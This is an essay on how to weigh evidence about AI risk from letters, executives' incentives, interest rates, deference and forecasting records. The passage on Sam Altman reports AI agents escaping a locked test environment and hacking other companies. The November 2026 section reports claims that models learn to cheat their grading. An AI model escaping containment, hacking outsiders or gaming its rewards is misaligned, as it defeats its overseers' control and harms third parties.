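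Signing a letter usually requires a much smaller sacrifice. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so their staff had little reason to fear for their jobs. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list (copied in akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) withheld their names, some of them probably because they expected signing to harm them in some way.

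The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the letter's wording because people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The signatories' comments differed widely. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while another called what the industry was doing "insane and suicidal". A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely.

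How much you can learn from a signature therefore depends on which beliefs you are comparing. Suppose 15% of employees who put the risk of catastrophe at 30% would sign, along with 12% of those who put it at 3% and 1% of those who think it is science fiction. A signature would then be strong evidence that someone takes the danger seriously, with a likelihood ratio of at least 12. But it would barely help you tell whether they put the risk at 30% or 3%, because the likelihood ratio between those two groups is only 1.25.

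The number of people who did not sign is even less informative. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes from the first evening, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Many of the others may not have seen the letter yet. Anthropic's higher share could mean that its staff had learned something alarming, but it could also mean that worried people prefer to work there or that employees followed their chief executive.

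Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about extinction from AI, thought the letter was too mild. In his view, experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's chance of collapse, he argued, it would be closed at once, and the engineers would look bad if their joint statement began by promising better commutes. You could have learned more about each signatory from a blunter letter, but fewer people would have signed it.

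The letter is better evidence about what AI companies and governments might do. A Google engineer commented that coordination becomes possible once everyone knows that everyone else wants to slow down. Largely because of the letter, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that the world will handle AI sensibly. He could do this without changing his mind about how dangerous AI would be if nobody slowed down.

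Company leaders who call for a slowdown while continuing to build AI are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that one company pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had.

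This can be a sincere position. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose two companies each value the outcomes as follows.

| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 1 |

Each company would race without an agreement, but both would sign an enforceable one to slow down, because each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A leader with these preferences would call for an agreement and keep building until there was one. A leader who wanted to look responsible and expected the talks to fail would do the same, so you can't tell the two apart by what they say and do.

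You would learn more from how a leader responded to a proposal that required a sacrifice from the company, such as letting inspectors in or accepting a law that applied to its own models. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing development. A company that responded with a serious offer to its competitors would give better evidence of sincerity than one that only repeated its call for a global agreement.

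Money doesn't explain every leader's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, owns no equity in the company and earned $76,001 in 2024. Altman might still keep developing AI because he wants influence or expects AI to do a great deal of good. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Mowshowitz writes that Altman said OpenAI had at least partly halted to deal with its alignment problems. Stopping work is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, but most companies would do something similar after such an incident, whatever their leaders thought about extinction.

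### What interest rates might reveal

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their choices might be more informative. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that interest rates show whether markets expect AI to transform the world. If people expected to be many times richer in 20 years, or dead, they would have less reason to save now, and lower saving would raise interest rates.

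In a simple version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction,

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience adds 1%, θ is 1 and people expect the economy to grow by 2% a year. The rate is then 3%. If they expected growth of 10%, it would be 11%. If they expected growth of 2% and a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would be 8%. A low long-term rate would therefore suggest that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon. A high rate would not tell you which of the two they expected.

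Chow and colleagues find support for one part of this theory in surveys from many countries, where higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. A later paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. On the simple theory, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or think extreme outcomes less likely. That doesn't fit the idea that markets saw each new model as a step towards explosive growth, but there were only a few releases, and other news also moves bond prices.

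A low interest rate is also less reassuring than it looks. Someone who expects extinction can profit from that belief only if other investors start to worry while there is still time to spend the money. The economist Philip Trammell adds that traders with more money have more influence on a market price, and there is no clear reason to share their starting assumptions. He also suggests that even a decent chance of explosive growth might not change how most people should invest. If so, few investors would have bothered to study the question, and you could infer little from the price about what a careful study would find.

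### The argument about deferring to Yudkowsky

People who can't infer much from insiders' behaviour may look for someone whose verdict they can trust. For many people worried about AI, that person is Eliezer Yudkowsky, even though he has often warned against too much deference. He has probably thought about the risk for longer than anyone else, and by 2022 he was writing as though humanity was almost certain to die.

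In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than they would give any other smart person's who has studied the subject at length. He thought Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI more capable than humans, probably by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers in a basement making a discovery that let an AI rewrite itself and rapidly become far more capable, but progress since then has depended on huge amounts of data and computing power.

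Garfinkel admitted that he had deliberately picked Yudkowsky's bad predictions, so we can't use them to estimate how often Yudkowsky was right. An unfriendly reader could make a similar list about most people who have forecast technology for decades. Hanson, for example, had praised an AI project called Cyc that now looks like a dead end. But some of Garfinkel's examples are more relevant than others. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his current view of AI, since both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone unless someone prevents it.

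Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that people who work on a new subject will have a mixed record, and that those who never make bold claims have no embarrassing predictions to find. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident. But he also thought the main use of deference is to decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been far ahead of most people in recognizing them. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities.

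Ngo also pointed out that some people publicly state their independent impressions, while others state their all-things-considered views. The first group will look more overconfident. If you therefore defer only to the second group, you may be deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google, objected that exact probabilities matter a lot for some decisions. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. AI would spare people in one case in 10,000 if the risk is 99.99%, and in half of cases if it is 50%. Someone who fully adopted the higher number would therefore think such work 5,000 times less valuable than someone who adopted the lower one.

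This difference nearly disappears if you give the pessimist only part of the weight, for example by taking a weighted average of their estimate and the 5% your other advisers give.

| Weight you give the pessimist | Your estimate if the pessimist says 95% | Your estimate if the pessimist says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 14% |
| 20% | 23% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% |

Ngo is right that it hardly matters whether the pessimist's estimate is 95% or 99.99%, but it matters a lot whether you give that estimate 10% or 50% of the weight. Track records like the one Garfinkel discussed are one way to choose the weight. Instead of averaging probabilities, Ngo would give each worldview a share of your money or time, and the most influence over the decisions that matter most under that worldview. Shah replied that the size of the shares would then matter just as much.

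Garfinkel later said he should either have argued more fully for his claim about how much to defer, or presented his examples only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also wished he had explained how he chose them. He had read old essays and mailing lists, formed a bad impression of Yudkowsky's record, and written down the cases that came to mind. He said he might drop one example, about a mathematical argument for AI risk, because commenters had suggested a more charitable reading. He still thought that people should discuss influential thinkers' records in public, and that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true.

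### Whose forecasts have been better?

A fairer comparison would use forecasts that many people made on the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such forecasts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and scored the short-term questions in 2025. On four questions about AI's performance in tests, experts had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%.

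The Olympiad result alone has a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, in favour of the experts. The superforecasters probably made the same mistake on all four questions, by expecting AI to improve too slowly, so the four results are much weaker evidence than four unrelated ones. Multiplying their ratios, which are about 2.5 each, would give roughly 40:1 and overstate the evidence.

These results don't clearly favour the worried side, even though the experts were also more worried about extinction. Across all the short-term questions, which covered other subjects as well as AI, the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was. Predicting how soon AI will solve mathematics problems is also only part of judging whether it will kill everyone.

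### Deferring less, or more selectively

Thomas Larsen, an AI researcher, thinks superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should hardly change yours. He accepts deferring to people who have a good record on the exact subject, who work in a field that strongly selects for being right, who keep giving you correct arguments, or who are honest and much smarter than you. Mathematicians meet the second condition on mathematics, because others can check their proofs. Larsen thinks superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI.

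Critics replied that nobody meets the first condition, because forecasting AI risk involves predicting what AI can do, how it will be regulated and how fast companies will adopt it, and no one has a good record on all of these. They also objected that Larsen was partly using his own views about AI to decide whose arguments were good. Larsen accepted this but didn't see it as a problem, since people have to judge arguments somehow. His experience that superforecasters know little about AI may not apply to all of them. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, could summarise the case for concern well.

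Larsen also worries that if everyone in a group keeps adjusting their beliefs towards everyone else's, people have fewer new ideas and the beliefs they pass on get vaguer. An essay from March 2026 gives an extreme example of deference. Its author felt less qualified than every well-known forecaster of AI timelines, and half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose which one to plan a career around. The author later concluded that nobody can defer neutrally, because choosing between superforecasters and company leaders means deciding whether general accuracy or inside information matters more, and that requires knowing something about AI.

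But refusing to defer is no better if it means working out AI timelines from scratch. Ajeya Cotra, who has written influential forecasts of AI timelines, now takes a middle course by deferring heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She thinks they understand the theoretical arguments about as well as she does and have far more practical experience with the latest models. Her approach makes sense because she can judge the arguments and knows what experience she lacks, and it limits her deference to timelines.

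If you then hear the same timeline from Cotra and from one of those engineers, you should count it little more than once.

Trammell proposes a test for when to trust a group with unusual views. Under this test, you should move towards the group's view if its members reached it by learning something, and away from it if they already held it when they joined, compared with what an outsider would assume. In his example, half of people start out thinking a claim is 33% likely, and the other half start at 50%. Anna does research that has a 10% chance of raising her estimate by 17 points, a 10% chance of lowering it by 17 points and an 80% chance of finding nothing. Afterwards she says the claim is 50% likely.

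An outsider can't tell whether Anna started at 50% and found nothing or started at 33% and found something. The first case is eight times as likely, so an outsider at 33% should move only to about 35%. But a friend at 33% who knows she started there too can infer that her research was informative, and should move to 50%. A friend who knows she started at 50% should not move.

AI safety has people of both kinds. Some joined because they were already worried. Others changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was publicly fairly dismissive of AI risk before he came to take it seriously. The test is hard to apply from outside, because you need to know how people's views developed. It also doesn't show whether what they learned was true, since people can change their minds after reading a bad argument or making new friends.

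### Two statements from November 2026

In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, had told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to cheat the grading.

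Researchers can check part of this by testing whether models cheat on tasks and whether they do it more after further training. But you have to trust Christiano on how likely a model that cheats on tests is to seize power one day, and on why this might happen within three years. He is more like the engineer at the footbridge than the stranger, because he knows the training methods well. Still, nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers, and "high" could mean 20% or 60%.

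Three years without a takeover wouldn't settle the question either. If Christiano means a 30% chance of takeover in that time and a sceptic says 1%, someone who had trusted both equally would then be only 59% confident that the sceptic was right.

The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* why he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

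Patel seems to pass Trammell's test, since he changed his mind because of something he learned. You can also check the progress in mathematics without trusting him, because mathematicians and computers can verify the proofs. But if you had already taken that progress into account, his change of mind gives you little extra evidence.

You can't yet check whether AI research will go the same way as mathematics. A computer can check an AI's proof at once, but a researcher may need months and a great deal of computing power to find out whether an idea for a new model was good. Patel talks to many AI researchers, so he may know more about this than you do, but he may also be repeating what they believe.

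His forecast will be much easier to test than Christiano's. Suppose he gives his 2030 forecast an 80% chance and a doubter gives it 10%. The outcome will favour him by 8 to 1 if he is right, and the doubter by 4.5 to 1 if he is wrong. But even a correct forecast would not settle how dangerous such AI is, since the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration also expected AI to surpass humans at most mental work this century.
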